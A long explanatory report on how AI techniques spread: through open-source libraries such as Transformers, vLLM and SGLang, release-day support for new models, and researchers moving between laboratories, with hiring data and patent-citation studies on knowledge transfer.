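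*PyTorch Pretrained Bert*, the package's page on PyPI (Python's public software index), describes the code as an "op-for-op" reimplementation, meaning that each operation in Google's program has a counterpart in PyTorch. The package also included a script for converting Google's trained weights. This made the port easy to check, because two programs that perform the same operations on the same weights should give the same answers. According to the PyPI page for a later version, *PyTorch Pretrained BERT*, the port should score about 91 on SQuAD, a question-answering test, matching Google's own code.

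By then the package also covered OpenAI's GPT and Transformer-XL. GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and XLM followed, as PyPI's *Repository of pre-trained NLP Transformer models* shows. Hugging Face renamed the package twice, finally calling it Transformers after the attention-based design that all these models share.

### What the library standardises

A model in Transformers has four parts:

- the model definition, which is the code that turns a list of tokens into an output
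- a configuration file, which names the architecture and gives its dimensions, such as the number of layers
- a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number
- the weights

The tokenizer must match the one used in training, or the model will receive the wrong numbers for the input text. Hugging Face defines most models in a single file each, so a reader can follow a model's whole design without searching the rest of the library.

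The function from_pretrained() downloads and loads these files, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. In *Transformers*, Wolf, Debut and colleagues (2019) give the example of FlauBERT, a French version of BERT, which takes two lines of code to load. A researcher can often try another laboratory's model by changing only the name in those lines.

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face's website, the Hub. The research institute AllenAI used it to distribute SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific papers. The software company Plotly found a summarisation model there and used it without machine learning expertise. By 2020 the Hub held 2,097 models from its users, and more than 400 people outside Hugging Face had contributed to the Transformers library.

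### PagedAttention and vLLM

Hugging Face writes its model definitions mainly for people to read. A company that serves a model to thousands of users also needs speed, which depends largely on how the software uses GPU memory.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each new one, attention uses the keys of all earlier tokens and also their value vectors, which carry the content. Computing those keys and values again at every step would be slow, so the software stores them in GPU memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculate its size for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Each token needs

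2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes

or 800 KB. The first 2 counts the key and the value, 5,120 is the length of each vector, 40 is the number of layers, and the last 2 is the number of bytes per number. The longest text OPT can handle has 2,048 tokens, so a single request can take up 1.6 GB.

The cache limits how many requests a GPU can handle at once, which greatly affects speed. To produce a token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. If it works on 50 requests together, it reads the weights once for all 50. On a GPU with 40 GB of memory, OPT-13B's weights take 26 GB, leaving about 12 GB for the cache, enough for 15,700 tokens.

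Earlier software kept each request's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the software reserved space for the maximum. At 2,048 tokens per request, the GPU in this example has room for only 7 requests. If each ends after 300 tokens, 85% of the reserved space stays empty. Reservations of different sizes also leave gaps that are too small to use. When Kwon and colleagues measured existing systems, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held data from actual tokens.

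PagedAttention divides the memory into small blocks that each hold 16 tokens by default. A request gets a new block only when its last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records where each one is. A 300-token request needs 19 blocks, which can hold 304 tokens, so it wastes only 4 places. The same GPU can handle 51 such requests instead of 7. Operating systems have managed memory in much this way since the 1960s.

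Requests can also share blocks. If a user asks for several answers to one prompt, the software stores the prompt's blocks once and copies a block only when it has to change that block for one of the answers. In tests with short prompts, sharing saved 6% to 10% of the blocks. It saved 38% to 55% in beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and repeatedly extends the best ones.

Looking up scattered blocks slows the attention kernel (the GPU program that computes attention) in vLLM, the serving program that Kwon and colleagues built around PagedAttention. The kernel took 20% to 26% longer than the one in FasterTransformer, NVIDIA's serving library, but vLLM's larger batches more than made up for the delay.

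Kwon and colleagues compared vLLM with two baselines, FasterTransformer and Orca. FasterTransformer had no scheduler, so they wrote one for it. Orca was a research system that was not publicly available, so they had to write their own version and assume how Orca allocated memory. They tested one version that always reserved space for 2,048 tokens, one that reserved up to twice the space a request would need, and one that was given the length of every answer in advance, which would be impossible in a real system.

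On a set of ChatGPT conversations, vLLM handled 2.7 to 8 times as many requests per second as the version of Orca that always reserved the maximum memory, with similar delays. It handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many as the version that knew output lengths in advance, and up to 22 times as many as FasterTransformer. The paper reports an overall two- to fourfold improvement over earlier systems. The advantage was smaller for a 175-billion-parameter model with short texts, because its eight GPUs had ample spare memory.

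vLLM was itself built largely from techniques that had spread through code and papers. Its developers adapted FasterTransformer's attention kernel, used Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism, and wrote their model definitions with PyTorch and Transformers. Like Orca, vLLM chooses its batch afresh for every token, so that a new request doesn't have to wait for all the old ones to finish.

A laboratory can adopt a serving technique like PagedAttention without changing or retraining its model. Training is often the slowest stage of the adoption lag, so avoiding it can speed adoption.

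### SGLang

*SGLang* (2023) introduced vLLM's main open-source rival. Its best-known technique, RadixAttention, keeps the caches of earlier requests in a tree. If a thousand requests begin with the same instructions, the tree stores the cache for those instructions once, and each request adds a branch where its text differs. vLLM's original design could also share the cache for a common beginning, but the operator had to specify that beginning in advance.

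The two programs have since grown more alike, and vLLM now has prefix caching too. The SGLang paper listed using slower kinds of memory as future work. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026), SGLang can now move parts of the tree from the GPU to ordinary memory or disk and load them back when a request needs them.

### From a pull request to a running model

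A new architecture usually reaches other groups in these steps:

1. A contributor, who may work for the laboratory that trained the model, writes a definition and submits it to Transformers as a pull request, a proposed change for the maintainers to review. The library's modular format lets the contributor reuse code from earlier models, which leaves far fewer lines to write and check.
2. The maintainers accept the definition and include it in a release.
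3. The laboratory uploads the weights, tokenizer and configuration file to the Hub.
4. A user calls from_pretrained(). Transformers finds the architecture's name in the configuration file and selects the matching definition.
5. Fine-tuning tools such as Unsloth and Axolotl use the same definition to train the model further.
6. A serving program loads the model. As vLLM's *Supported Models* explains, the configuration file also shows whether vLLM has its own implementation of the architecture. If it doesn't, vLLM can run the definition from Transformers. SGLang switches to that definition automatically, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers backend integration in SGLang*.

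vLLM has been able to run Transformers definitions since April 2025. At first it replaced only the attention code with its own faster version, so developers who wanted the best speed still wrote a second implementation by hand. Mellor and Lysandre (2026), in *Native-speed vLLM transformers modeling backend*, describe how vLLM now rewrites other parts of a definition as well. A readable definition, for example, multiplies a token's vector by three matrices in turn to get its query, key and value. vLLM recognises this pattern and puts the three matrices side by side, so that one larger multiplication gives the same result.

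Mellor and Lysandre found that this method was at least as fast as vLLM's handwritten code on three Qwen3 models, with 4, 32 and 235 billion parameters. It did not yet work for models with linear attention, which needs less computation than the usual kind, and it was unlikely to work for custom code that a developer had uploaded to the Hub without adding it to the library. vLLM's developers have replaced some of their handwritten code with this method. Olmo, Mistral Large 3 and HunyuanVL are among the models that moved to their Transformers definitions, according to the notes for version 0.26.0.

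Hugging Face's announcement, *Transformers v5* (2025), describes the library as a "source of truth" for model definitions, a role that was a central aim of version 5. Hugging Face had been adding one to three models a week for five years, and the number of architectures in the library had grown from 40 to more than 400. The company was also building a tool to find the existing architecture that a new model most resembles, and planned to have the tool draft the pull request for adding the model.

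Other software depends on these definitions too. Developers can convert a Transformers model for llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on personal computers. MLX, a framework for Apple's chips, can read the library's weight files directly. Version 5 of Transformers also added paged attention, about two years after the vLLM paper, and dropped TensorFlow, the framework BERT was originally written in.

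### Support on the day of release

Developers of open-weight models now often arrange for the main libraries to support a model on its release day. On 15 July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters that accepts text, images and sound. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists support that day in Transformers, SGLang, vLLM and llama.cpp. Hugging Face released a new version of Transformers the same day, but vLLM users needed a nightly build, a test version published before the official release.

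Inkling's design was awkward for serving software. One unusual feature is the short convolution, which mixes each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. If x is one number in a token's vector and t is the token's position, the result is

yₜ = xₜ + w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + w₃xₜ₋₃

where the model learns the four weights w during training. The calculation is cheap, but it occurs four times in every layer, and the software has to remember the earlier numbers. These are not part of the ordinary key-value cache.

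Both serving teams reused existing code to store the convolution's numbers. Many models include sliding-window attention, in which a token draws only on recent tokens, so the software can discard old keys and values. vLLM treats the convolution's numbers as the cache of an extra sliding-window layer. SGLang puts them in memory that its developers had set up for Mamba layers, although Inkling has no such layers. Work on one laboratory's design can therefore make later designs easier to support, which may encourage laboratories to choose designs that the libraries can already handle.

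Inkling's attention needed new code. Most models rotate each token's query and key to mark its position. Inkling instead adds a learned number to each pair of tokens' score, based on the distance between them. Looking up this number separately for every pair is slow, so Thinking Machines and the firm Colfax Research wrote a kernel that rearranges the numbers first. For the token at position 5, the list by distance (0, 1, 2 and so on) becomes a list by position (5, 4, 3 and so on), which the GPU can load in large pieces along with the keys. vLLM's developers report that they integrated this kernel directly.

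The laboratory therefore supplied code as well as a description of its design, and it must have shared both before the release. Inkling came out a week after Mellor and Lysandre announced that a single model definition could run at full speed, yet vLLM and SGLang both built custom implementations. An unusual architecture still needs its own engineering, and here two teams duplicated some of the work.

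vLLM's implementation matched the reference on most tests, including one of finding information in texts of up to 221,000 tokens. With texts of about 878,000 tokens, it scored 71%, against 81% for the reference. vLLM's developers noted that scores varied more between runs at that length, and they were still working on the problem. SGLang could run Inkling on AMD's GPUs from the first day, but vLLM could not because it had no AMD version of the attention kernel. NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4* gives instructions for both programs, with vLLM for long agent tasks and SGLang for image and audio input.

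Other groups could also train Inkling further once LMSYS added it to Miles, software for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Miles ran Inkling on a customised version of Megatron. Few groups had the hardware to run or train Inkling, since it needs 2 TB of GPU memory in its 16-bit form and 600 GB in a compressed one.

A library's first working version of a new model is often slow. Within three weeks of the release of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, vLLM's developers increased the model's throughput fivefold on a test of agent tasks, partly with new kernels from DeepSeek. Older installations may also not support a new model, so Royer (2026), in *How to check if your model is supported by vLLM*, advises users to check that their version of vLLM includes the model's architecture.

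### Who develops and uses vLLM

vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, with gifts from companies including Google, IBM, Intel, Samsung SDS, VMware and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts the project, and much of the work comes from company employees. The notes for version 0.27.0, which came out in August 2026, count 561 changes from 242 contributors, 64 of them new, according to vLLM.

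Inferact, a company that aims to turn vLLM into the world's inference engine, plays a large part in this work and led the support for Inkling. Between 15 October and 12 November 2026, vLLM's blog announced release-day support for nine models, and Inferact is listed as an author on five of the posts. In September, eight engineers described how they had made Moonshot's Kimi K3 run 2.8 times as fast. Four worked for Inferact, two for the software company Red Hat, and one each for NVIDIA and Huawei, which sell competing AI chips.

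Chipmakers have a reason to contribute, since customers will avoid a chip that cannot run the latest models. Model developers want their models to be easy to run, and some write the supporting code themselves. NVIDIA did so for its Nemotron models, and Mistral helped with Mistral Large 4. SGLang depends on similar partnerships. For Inkling, the cloud company Modal trained a small extra model that speeds up text generation.

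Several companies have said they use vLLM. In vLLM's list of posts, Amazon's cloud engineers describe using it to serve dozens of fine-tuned models, and Docker describes building it into a tool for running models. Serving software now also matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many answers. Researchers at Meta used vLLM for reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model with Google's TPU chips. Their improvements to several programs, including vLLM, cut each training cycle from about 100 minutes to 56 seconds.

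There is much less evidence about the largest closed models. vLLM supports OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a team at Google wrote the post about Gemma 4, but both are open-weight models that other people run on their own machines. OpenAI and Google could help open-source libraries support these models and still run ChatGPT and Gemini on entirely private software.

### Downloads and adoption

Hugging Face reported in December 2025 that Transformers was being installed through pip, Python's standard installer, more than 3 million times a day, up from 20,000 when version 4 came out in 2020. The total had passed 1.2 billion. These figures show that Transformers is very widely used, but they can't be converted into a number of users or laboratories. Many installations are automatic, and a busy team whose server reinstalls all its software after every code change can account for hundreds a day. Another company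 may download the library once and copy it to thousands of machines.

The number of installs is a poor measure of how techniques spread, because everyone who installs the library gets all of its architectures, including hundreds they will never run. The number of models on the Hugging Face Hub has a similar problem. Hugging Face counted more than 750,000 compatible sets of weights when it announced version 5 of Transformers, and more than a million in the library's 2026 documentation, *Transformers*. The earlier figure works out to almost 1,900 for each architecture, so most were probably adapted or compressed copies of a much smaller number of models.

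A technique's appearance in another laboratory's model is better evidence that it has spread. In August 2026 vLLM added kernels for attention residuals, a feature of Kimi K3 that lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones. On 12 November Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small, which also uses attention residuals. Either the technique had spread to Thinking Machines or the laboratory had found it independently. But vLLM's kernels only run a finished model, and Thinking Machines would have had to choose the design before training. The library made both models easier to use but did not necessarily pass the idea from one laboratory to the other.

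vLLM probably had a more direct part in spreading DSpark, a form of speculative decoding. In this kind of technique, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gave a token a probability of q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). A token with q = 0.5 and p = 0.4, for example, has an 80% chance of acceptance. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement in a way that makes up for the difference, so the final text follows the large model's own probabilities exactly.

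Between 15 October and 12 November 2026, vLLM announced DSpark support for Muse Spark Open, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, Mistral Large 4 and Inkling 2 Small, each on the day the model was released. A developer can train a draft model after the main model is finished, and vLLM already includes the code to run the two together. DSpark can therefore spread much faster than a new kind of attention, which a laboratory normally has to build into its next large training run.

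## What do AI researchers take with them when they change laboratories?

Libraries spread only the know-how that someone has turned into code. A laboratory that wants the rest can try to hire people who have it. An engineer who adapted Muon at Moonshot and then moved to a competitor would bring general skills that apply to almost any model, such as writing software for hundreds of GPUs and tracing the cause of a crash. She would also remember experiments that failed, settings that work, and the model sizes at which those settings stop working. Moonshot published a few of these settings, including the threshold of 100 in QK-Clip, but a large training run depends on many more. She would also have a sense of which ideas deserve a large share of the computing budget. That judgement is hard to check, because laboratories rarely return to experiments they decided not to run.

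Much of this is confidential. Her general skill is her own, but Moonshot usually owns its code, data, and unpublished settings and results. This boundary is hard to keep in practice, because even a recruit who refuses to name her old employer's learning rate will remember which ideas failed there, and she may steer her new colleagues away from them without giving a reason. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI extracted confidential information from prospective hires, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

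### Why failed experiments are worth remembering

Papers mostly describe what worked. A failure is awkward to publish because the cause may be a bug or a badly chosen setting, and ruling those out takes more runs. A company also gains little by helping rivals avoid the same failure. Moonshot did describe the failed trial that led to QK-Clip, but it also had a solution to present.

A recruit who remembers which fixes have failed can save a laboratory time and computation. Suppose a laboratory has ten possible fixes for an unstable training run, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. Testing them one at a time in random order takes 5.5 trials on average, or eleven weeks. If a recruit has already seen six of them fail, only four remain, and the average falls to 2.5 trials, or five weeks. With enough GPUs, the laboratory could run all the trials at once and finish in two weeks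 either way, but the recruit's knowledge would still reduce the computation by 60%.

BigScience lost months to problems with FP16, which fits this pattern. Having an engineer from the Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed team on staff from the start might have saved most of that time.

Experiments can cost far more than the run that produces the finished model. DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 covered only the final run. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, cite expert estimates that put the true compute costs closer to $500 million. If that is right, the final run accounted for little more than 1% of the total. The estimate is disputed, and the rest probably includes successful work and equipment that DeepSeek also used for other models. Even so, a recruit who could help a laboratory avoid a modest fraction of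 its failed experiments would be worth a lot of money.

Researchers' memories of failed experiments can also mislead their new employers. An engineer who tried the plain Muon optimizer on a large model in late 2024 might have told her next employer that it didn't scale. Her report would have been accurate about her own experiment, but the employer would have missed a method that worked well at scale once Moonshot added weight decay and rescaled the updates.

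### The Transformer's authors leave Google

Eight researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models, and all eight have since left Google. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere in 2019, Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in 2023. Niki Parmar had joined Anthropic by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

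OpenAI and Anthropic were both using the Transformer before these researchers joined them. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it in June 2018, a year after the paper and three years before Kaiser arrived, and Anthropic was training Transformers long before Parmar joined. Google had published code as well as the paper, so the two companies did not need these recruits to get the basic design, whatever else they added.

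Noam Shazeer's career includes a clearer case. In 2019, while at Google, Shazeer published multi-query attention, in which each attention head has its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. This shrinks the key-value cache. In OPT-13B, which has 40 heads, the cache would fall from 800 KB per token to 20 KB. Shazeer left Google in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 the company listed multi-query attention among the methods it used to serve its models cheaply, and cited Shazeer's paper.

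Character.AI had both the technique and its inventor, Shazeer, and the company documented using it. But the paper had been public for two years when Shazeer left, so any start-up could have used the technique. He may have known better than most how to train such a model without losing quality, but Character.AI's account doesn't show whether that knowledge mattered.

In 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology for a reported $2.7 billion and rehired the company's co-founders, Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas (Kahn, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, 2026). The licence is a documented transfer of technology, which is rare among these cases, but the public doesn't know which techniques it covered or whether Google used them. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes the payment as the price of hiring Shazeer and part of the Character.AI team, so Google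 may have paid less for the technology than for the people.

### OpenAI's staff found Anthropic, and Meta's found Mistral

Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Five of the seven had co-written OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, with Brown as first author. Kaplan and McCandlish had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how a model's error falls as its size, data and computation grow. By December 2021, Anthropic's researchers had published a study in which they again measured how results changed with size, using models with up to 52 billion parameters.

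The same people used the same method at a new company, which is good evidence that a research approach moved with them. Scaling laws also directly inform judgements about where to use computation. The reuse is weaker evidence that Anthropic depended on unpublished knowledge, because OpenAI had published both papers. EleutherAI, which had none of GPT-3's authors, released GPT-NeoX-20B only two months after Anthropic's study, with only OpenAI's published learning rates to work from. Brown and his colleagues presumably knew which other values OpenAI had tried, but no public document records what they did with that knowledge.

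Meta published LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, founded Mistral in Paris that April with Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind. Five months later, in September, the company released Mistral 7B, which beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size on the tests in Mistral's paper. Four of that paper's 18 authors had also co-written the LLaMA paper, and another, Teven Le Scao, had been a lead author on BLOOM, an earlier language model.

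Mistral started from nothing and released a competitive model in five months, so it must have had skilled people. But the LLaMA paper had already given the architecture, the optimizer settings and the sources of the training data. Mistral's two main changes to the attention mechanism also came from published work at other laboratories. Mistral disclosed very little about its own data, so outsiders cannot tell whether lessons from Meta made the difference in its handling of data.

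DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, had no one from the LLaMA team, yet it released its first language model in late November 2023, about as soon after its founding as Mistral 7B came after Mistral's. The model followed LLaMA's design closely, and in January 2024 DeepSeek's researchers reported that its largest version outperformed the largest Llama 2 model. This suggests that a new company could move that fast without anyone from that team, but the comparison doesn't measure what Mistral's founders brought, because the two companies had different resources and trained models of very different sizes.

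### From Meta's offers of 2025 to the moves of 2026

In July 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta had also paid billions in a deal with the data company Scale AI that brought over Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the group. Axios reported that several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

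The offers show that Meta expected a few individuals to be extremely valuable, but not what it expected to learn from them. A company might pay such sums for judgement and memory, but it might also want to weaken a rival or attract recruits who want famous colleagues. Meta released a number of new models in 2026, but it was also spending heavily on computing power. Nobody outside the company has traced a particular technique in those models to a particular recruit, so we know only that researchers moved and a similar product followed.

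Luke Metz's career shows how quickly researchers now move between laboratories. Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, which later released Inkling. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Metz, along with Barret Zoph and Sam Schoenholz. All three had worked at OpenAI before joining the founding team at Thinking Machines, according to Fortune (2026). By late August Metz had moved to Meta, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Zoph left OpenAI the same month to become a vice president at Google DeepMind. He had earlier spent six years at Google Brain, one of the groups that became Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*.

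Within eight months, Meta and Google had each hired someone with recent experience at both OpenAI and Thinking Machines. Recent experience matters because unpublished settings go out of date. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and did not return would know little about how it trained models in 2026.

After OpenAI's rehiring, an unnamed source told *Wired* that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors, according to The Decoder. The claim remains unproven, and Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the hires, said the company did not share the concerns of Mira Murati, who runs Thinking Machines. Simo also said the move had been in the works for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). Murati replaced Zoph as chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch. Lilian Weng, another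 co-founder, left Thinking Machines in the summer, the fourth to do so within a year. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI.

Inkling's weights are public, so anyone can study what Murati's team built after leaving OpenAI. But a researcher would need to see both companies' models to show that a technique went from one to the other, and OpenAI's best models are private.

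Google lost more prominent people than it gained in 2026. Shazeer, by then a co-leader of its Gemini models, announced a move to OpenAI on 18 June. A day later, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. In August, Jeff Dean stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief scientist to start a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

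People who move as a group can preserve knowledge that no single member has. A large training run involves specialists in data, optimizers and GPU code, and each may know only part of why it worked. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel can also keep working together without having to learn one another's habits. DeepMind published AlphaFold's method and code in 2021, so Anthropic could get both without hiring anyone. It more likely wanted people who could do something comparable again.

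Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May, according to *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A good deal of Karpathy's know-how was public before the move, because he had already taught many people how to pre-train models through free lectures and code, including the training program that the Muon speed contest started from.

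### How many researchers move, and where

Well-known departures are a poor guide to how often researchers change laboratories, because reporters are more likely to write about a Nobel laureate who leaves than about a hundred engineers who stay. The most detailed figures on the leading laboratories come from Zeki Data, a British company that sells data on technical staff. It used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 people at 10 companies. The sample includes research scientists, machine learning engineers and similar staff but leaves out managers, executives and interns. Nolan (2026) reports the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

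Anthropic hired 25% of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, Meta hired 21% and OpenAI hired 14%. These hires gave each competitor many chances to learn how DeepMind worked.

Zeki also compared how many people each company hired with how many it lost:

| Company | Period | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | second quarter of 2023 | about 12 |
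| Google DeepMind | third quarter of 2026 | about 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

These ratios are poor measures of loyalty because a company that doubles its hiring doubles its ratio even if the same number of people leave. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Since 2022, the research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If Anthropic began 2025 with 100 such people and grew at that rate, it gained a net 152 people. With 22 hires for each departure, about 7 people must have left. The same calculation gives about 21 departures for every 100 people at OpenAI. These results are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years, but Anthropic seems to have kept a larger share of its staff than OpenAI.

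At two hires for each departure, DeepMind would have gained specialists in language and multimodal models, although Zeki calls the change a net loss. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined, so for every 100 departures, about 31 specialists would join and 19 would leave. The newcomers might know less about DeepMind's systems.

Public profiles also miss people who don't keep one, and Zeki has a commercial interest in the subject. Academic studies describe their methods more fully but cover a much broader workforce. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, drew on about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI terms to identify AI jobs, and counted a move between companies whenever someone left an AI job and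 next worked for a different parent company.

Between 2010 and 2022 these moves became more concentrated. The top tenth of recruiting companies received 55.8% of the moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Li and colleagues also estimated how past recruitment affects later recruitment. In their model, a company's chance of attracting the next worker is proportional to

kᵅ

where k is the number it has already attracted. If α is 1, a company with twice the past recruits attracts twice as many new ones. For AI workers in the United States α was 1.046, so the company would attract about 2.06 times as many. For other workers it was 0.965, or about 1.95 times as many. The advantage of already having AI staff was therefore real but small.

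Li and colleagues ranked companies by their position in the network of job moves between companies and called the top tenth the core. In an average year, 72.6% of companies in the American AI core stayed in the core, compared with 90.5% for other kinds of work. More central companies later had somewhat higher market valuations, possibly because recruits brought useful knowledge or because good recruits prefer companies with a promising future.

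The study has some limitations as evidence about laboratories. It ends in 2022, before most of the moves described above. It includes only moves between companies with headquarters in the same region, so it would have missed researchers who left Meta for Mistral even if it had run longer. It also counts people who leave an AI job for unrelated work at another company. A second study, *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), uses American records from 2010 to 2023 and identifies about 1.2 million AI workers, nearly 60 times as many people as Zeki followed. Very few of them can have worked on frontier models. This study treats two companies as linked if one has hired a single AI worker from the other within five years.

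DeepMind's loss of staff may also be connected with its restrictions on publishing. In 2025 it introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers on generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the laboratory's position in the job market worsened at about the same time, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive to people who want to publish. Several current and former employees gave other reasons, including pay and a shift from open-ended research to products. If secrecy does drive researchers away, they may take with them some of the ideas that a laboratory kept out of its papers.

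### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

DeepSeek reached the frontier with little sign of hiring from American laboratories. Zegart, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, and Johnston studied the 223 people credited on the company's five main papers from January 2024 to early 2025. They found career records for 211 in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, and known affiliations for 201.

Of those 201 authors, 111 had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, but 31 of them had stayed for just one year. The 65 American institutions in the study are mostly universities and hospitals. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear.

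The DeepSeek authors were experienced researchers, however. Zegart and Johnston compared them with the people credited on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median OpenAI author had 338. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. The median h-index was 7 for DeepSeek and 6 for OpenAI. DeepSeek could find general research skill in China and did not need to import it from a competitor.

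Weaknesses in OpenAlex affect these numbers in both directions. It builds career histories from the affiliations printed on papers, so it would miss an engineer who spent three years at OpenAI and published nothing. It can also merge the records of people who share a name. The American affiliations include a fuel-cell manufacturer, a charity for infants and a children's hospital in Boston (listed as one author's current employer), which suggests that some records belong to other people. Such mistakes would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The sample also includes some employees who labelled data or worked on business and compliance.

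Johnston and Zegart's update for the Hoover Institution, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), added two papers, the second from April 2026, and brought the number of authors studied to 356. The pattern hardly changed. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had at least one American affiliation, and most of them were now in China. These 80 averaged 4,108 citations, more than any other group in the study, so time in the United States may have mattered more than their numbers suggest. But a year at an American university gives a researcher general skill and contacts, not knowledge of OpenAI's settings or failed runs.

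The update also found 31 people credited on all seven papers. A core group that stays together for more than two years remembers what it tried that failed, so it has less need to hire people who know what failed elsewhere. Authorship is only a rough guide to who stayed, since DeepSeek has also credited people who had left.

Direct hiring from American laboratories therefore explains little of DeepSeek's success, unless a few key people are missing from the records. Hiring within China could explain more, because Microsoft has long run a large research laboratory in Beijing, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance train their own language models. These studies would count an engineer who joined DeepSeek from one of these employers as someone who had never left China.

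## Does hiring transfer knowledge, and what happens when it is restricted?

Economists have tried to measure the knowledge that recruits bring to a new employer, mostly by counting patent citations. A patent lists earlier patents that are relevant to the invention, so a citation suggests that the inventor built on the earlier work. If a company cites an inventor's old patents more often after hiring her, she has probably brought some of her knowledge with her.

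Citations are a noisy record of knowledge transfer. Patent examiners add many of them, and applicants add others to avoid lawsuits or to clarify their claims. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) cites survey evidence that only about half of the citations between patents reflect any flow of knowledge. Citations also don't show how the knowledge travelled. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) gives the example of a doctoral student who cites her adviser's papers but learned the ideas by working with the adviser.

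Patents are also an incomplete record of careers. Researchers who rely on them can detect a move only if the inventor files a patent at one company and later files another elsewhere. They miss a recruit who becomes a manager and teaches her new colleagues what she knows but never patents again.

### Semiconductor engineers

Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut published one of the first such studies in 1999. They took highly cited semiconductor patents and checked whether the patents citing them came from the same region more often than comparable patents did. They also used patent records to trace the inventors' careers. According to Azoulay and colleagues' summary, citations were more local where engineers often changed employers within the region, and less local where they often moved between regions. This pattern fits the idea that engineers carry knowledge with them, but regions differ in many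 other ways that could also explain it.

How knowledge spreads may also depend on its kind. A thesis on the same industry, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, found that knowledge of chip design spread locally but knowledge of chip fabrication did not.

*Learning-by-hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied the patents of individual engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new employer depended less on its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the company's core business. If the same holds in AI, a laboratory that has never trained a mixture-of-experts model would learn more from hiring a specialist in such models than a laboratory that has trained several.

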